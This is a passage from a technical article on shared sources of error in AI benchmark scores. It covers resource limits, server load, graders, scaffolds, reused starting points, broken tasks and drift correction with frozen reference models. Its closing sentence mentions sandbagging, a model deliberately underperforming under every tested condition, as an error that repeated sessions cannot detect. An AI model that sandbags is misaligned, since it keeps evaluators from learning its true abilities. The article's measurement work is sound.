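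Lost containers explain only part of the gap. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources made the benchmark easier by letting agents install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

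If the set-up states the limit, these gaps are differences between true scores rather than errors. They become errors on a leaderboard where every developer uses its own machines. If half of the models ran under the strictest limit and half without a cap, a 6-point gap would add 9 to the variance between models, as much as the true scores contribute in the example. The SWE-bench gap would add 0.6. The variance increases even if the limit lowers every model's score by the same amount, because each model has run under only one setting. A crossed design would assign this loss to B, but without crossing it is included in C.

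Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that no longer affected the scores.

The evidence that the time of day affects pass rates is much weaker. Anthropic reports anecdotally that pass rates fluctuated over the day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but it did not measure the effect. It recommends running public coding benchmarks at several times of day and on several days.

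In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, but ordinary sampling could explain nearly all of the total variance of those averages. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of about 0.0068. The published figures imply a total of about 0.0069. The paper also tested nearly 90 frequencies separately at the 5% level, so four or five should have passed by chance, and it lists six.

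Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, compared sessions more directly and found almost no effect of the date. They sent a language model identical requests to rank ten candidate solutions and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.805 for requests on the same day and 0.800 for requests on different days. Disagreement was common in both cases because the candidates were nearly tied.

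Server load may still affect results. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, other simultaneous requests raised disagreement 8.4-fold, even though the software was designed to give the same result at any batch size. Someone who controls the server should therefore vary the load directly, because running on another date may not change it much.

*GardenBench* (2026) tracks deployed models daily and found small fluctuations in all of them over two weeks in August 2026, with no consistent trend. Daily averages alone mix errors shared by all the runs in a session with errors specific to each run. Several runs on each day would separate them.

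The interface used to reach a model can also cause an error that all the runs share. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbots and to the APIs of the closest matching models, within seconds of each other so that drift would not affect the comparison. Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API. Repeating runs through only one interface would not reveal this gap.

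### Reused starting points

Some evaluations save money by reusing stored early results. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs to solve the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, then used an automatic search to improve the programs. When they repeated the search four times from one stored set of initial programs, the number of solved puzzles had a standard deviation of 0.19. With three newly drawn sets, the standard deviation was 2.24.

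An error bar from the stored set would have been about a twelfth of the proper size. Three draws give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and if the errors are normal, its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 14. But the interval for the repeated searches ends at about 0.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Fixing the starting point did not always make the results stable. In a second experiment, the model also revised programs during the search, and the provider generated new replies for each launch. Eight launches with the same initial programs and the same search seed solved between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The scores are not whole numbers because some puzzles give partial credit. Results differed between launches on 23 of the 120 puzzles.

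Each launch was a session as defined here. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute a standard deviation of 1.63 to an error that everything in a launch shares, and about 0.9 to variation between repetitions within it. Averaging three repetitions from one launch therefore reduces the total standard deviation only from 1.86 to 1.71. Averaging one repetition from each of three launches would reduce it to 1.07.

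A shared starting point can help when comparing two methods. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared the search with submitting the initial programs, using the same three sets for both, and the search solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles. A lucky set raises both results, so most of its effect cancels in the difference, and the average gain of 9.2 has a standard error of only 1.4.

### Prompts, graders and scaffolds

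When a language model marks the answers, the choice of marker can matter more than anything else. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, crossed items, prompt wordings, temperatures and models, and repeated every combination. For N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the variance of the average score has the form

Var(items)/N + Var(wordings)/V + Var(judges)/M + … + Var(repeats)/(N × V × M × R)

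with further terms for combinations such as items and judges. Repeats usually contribute least, because the formula divides their variance by everything. More items do nothing for the terms that belong to wordings and judges alone.

Messing had three models judge 141 responses on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone and repeats each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. The full design, with 120 times as many calls, would cut it by only another 5%.

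The results were quite different on MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for 2.7%. The average score ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

The figure for wording depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many answers broke off before giving one. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. Leaving it out seems right, since nobody would choose that prompt deliberately, but a careless developer could easily have used it, and repeated runs would not have revealed the problem.

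An interval that ignores such choices becomes less reliable with more data. In simulations based on votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing used one judge and one wording to estimate the average over the whole panel. Nominal 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data made them narrower without moving them towards the right value.

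The large share for judges on AILuminate mostly concerns B. A strict judge lowers every model's score, which shifts the distribution over models without widening it. Messing's analysis has no separate term for judges favouring particular models, an effect that would belong to C. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes that term and points out that only more judges, not more items, can reduce it.

Scaffold effects are a clear example of C. Messing analysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. He estimated that a scaffold's effect on a particular model, beyond its effect on all models, has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The variance is therefore about 12, three times the value in the running example. The leaderboard's published intervals include only variation between runs, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the scaffold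 variance is included, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

### The choice of questions

A benchmark uses the same questions in every run, so reruns show only the variation in repeated answers (W in Zhou and colleagues' formula), not the variation between questions (V). In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers in every run. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Reruns would show no noise, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

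A developer needs a second session to estimate the effect of a server, but not the effect of the questions. The benchmark already contains many questions, and if they are a fair sample of the ones the developer cares about, the differences between them show how much the score would change with a new sample. When there are few answers per question, the estimate needs a correction because the observed success rates include luck. In Wang's test with five answers per question, the estimated variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 questions.

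Much of this error cancels out when models are compared on the same questions, because similar models tend to get the same ones wrong. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the overall scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if each model answers each question once. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers to each question reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

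For checkpoints from one recipe, the choice of questions probably acts mostly as B. An easy set would raise the whole distribution but barely change its shape. In Wang's comparison of two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the error from the questions in SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the error from single answers. Models from different companies have more varied strengths, so the choice of questions could also change their ranking and widen the distribution.

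### Faulty tasks

A broken task can fail in the same way in every run, whatever the server or prompt. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Software agents found 200 broken tasks in a review that a researcher checked, and experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

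The faults can push scores down or up. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some instructions are incomplete or misleading, so correct work can fail. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents reviewing the tasks chose it in 4.1%.

We can put limits on a model's score on the sound tasks without knowing how it did on the broken ones. If exactly 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks could have passed every broken one, which leaves 50.3 out of 70, or 72% of the sound tasks. It could also have passed all the sound tasks and about a third of the broken ones. Its score on the sound tasks is therefore somewhere between 72% and 100%. Scoring each model on the sound tasks alone would remove this uncertainty, but repeating the runs would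 not reduce it.

The range also depends on which tasks the audit covered. Reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so faults that the filter missed would add to the 30%. Repairing a benchmark also changes the true scores. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were sound but too easy, since all the latest models solved them every time.

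### Subtracting drift with frozen references

If an error affects all units equally, the developer can measure it on units that have not changed and subtract it from the rest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters could choose the better answer, call a tie, or say both were bad.

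For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among the same voters over time, and it persisted after controlling for the type of prompt. Voters had apparently become harder to please, which made unchanged models appear to get worse.

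To remove the drift from each model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's effect from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Because the correction came entirely from other models' votes, this is good evidence that most of the drift was common to all the models. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, as one would expect if some of the drift was specific to individual models.

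The same method could work for a benchmark. A developer would run a few unchanged reference models in every session, measure how far their scores differ from their usual averages, and subtract that difference from the other models' scores. Models with downloadable weights would be safest, because a provider cannot change them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who use language models to label data keep a fixed set of items with known properties and rerun it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change.

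Using too few references can make the scores less accurate. Suppose B, C and ε each have a variance of 4, and C and ε are as variable for the reference models as for the checkpoints. Subtracting the deviation of one reference, run once, would remove the variance of 4 from B but add 8 from the reference's own C and ε. Subtracting the average deviation of four references would add only 2, and with 16 references it would add 0.5. Running one reference many times in the session would still add at least 4, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance from its C.

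Subtraction can also remove a real change in satisfaction. Chen and colleagues note that if users' needs have really grown, a measure of current satisfaction should fall for an unchanged model. They recommend reporting both the raw and corrected figures. Their references also received new prompts every month, so a fixed set of prompts and answers would have been a stricter standard.

### What can be varied and what cannot

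When a shared error comes from a condition that the developer can randomize, the best treatment is to assign that condition at random to each run. This turns the shared error into run error, which the recovery methods can handle. For other causes, the developer can only estimate how large the effect might be.

| Cause | Treatment | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Server, load and time | Random assignment of runs to sessions | Conditions that the provider hides |
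| Stored starting points | A new draw for every run | Little, if the draws are really new |
| Prompt wording and grader | Random choice from a panel | Errors common to the whole panel |
| Choice of questions | An error bar from differences between questions | Whether the questions suit the purpose |
| Resource limits and scaffold | Comparison of several settings, then a stated choice | Settings that nobody tried |
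| Faulty tasks | An audit, which gives a range | Faults that the reviewers missed |
| Test answers in the training data | None from the scores alone | The size of the effect |

Outside testers have the least control over the provider's servers. Zhu and Zhang found that none of the technical details four providers return with each answer predicted how stable the answers were, so testers cannot use them to sort runs by server. Wang and colleagues kept the network and subscription level fixed but could not rule out hidden routing between versions of a model. Testers can choose times and accounts at random, but this varies the server and model version only to the extent that the provider's routing depends on time or account.

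Judges on a panel can also share errors. If every judge accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the variance between judges is zero but the scores are still too high. Messing notes that finding out which judge is right takes outside evidence, such as human labels or items with known answers.

Some errors stay the same in every session anyone could arrange. If a model saw the test answers in training, its advantage persists across every server, prompt and grader. The covariance between sessions would then include the error, and so would the recovered distribution. The same is true of sandbagging, if the model does it under all the conditions tried.
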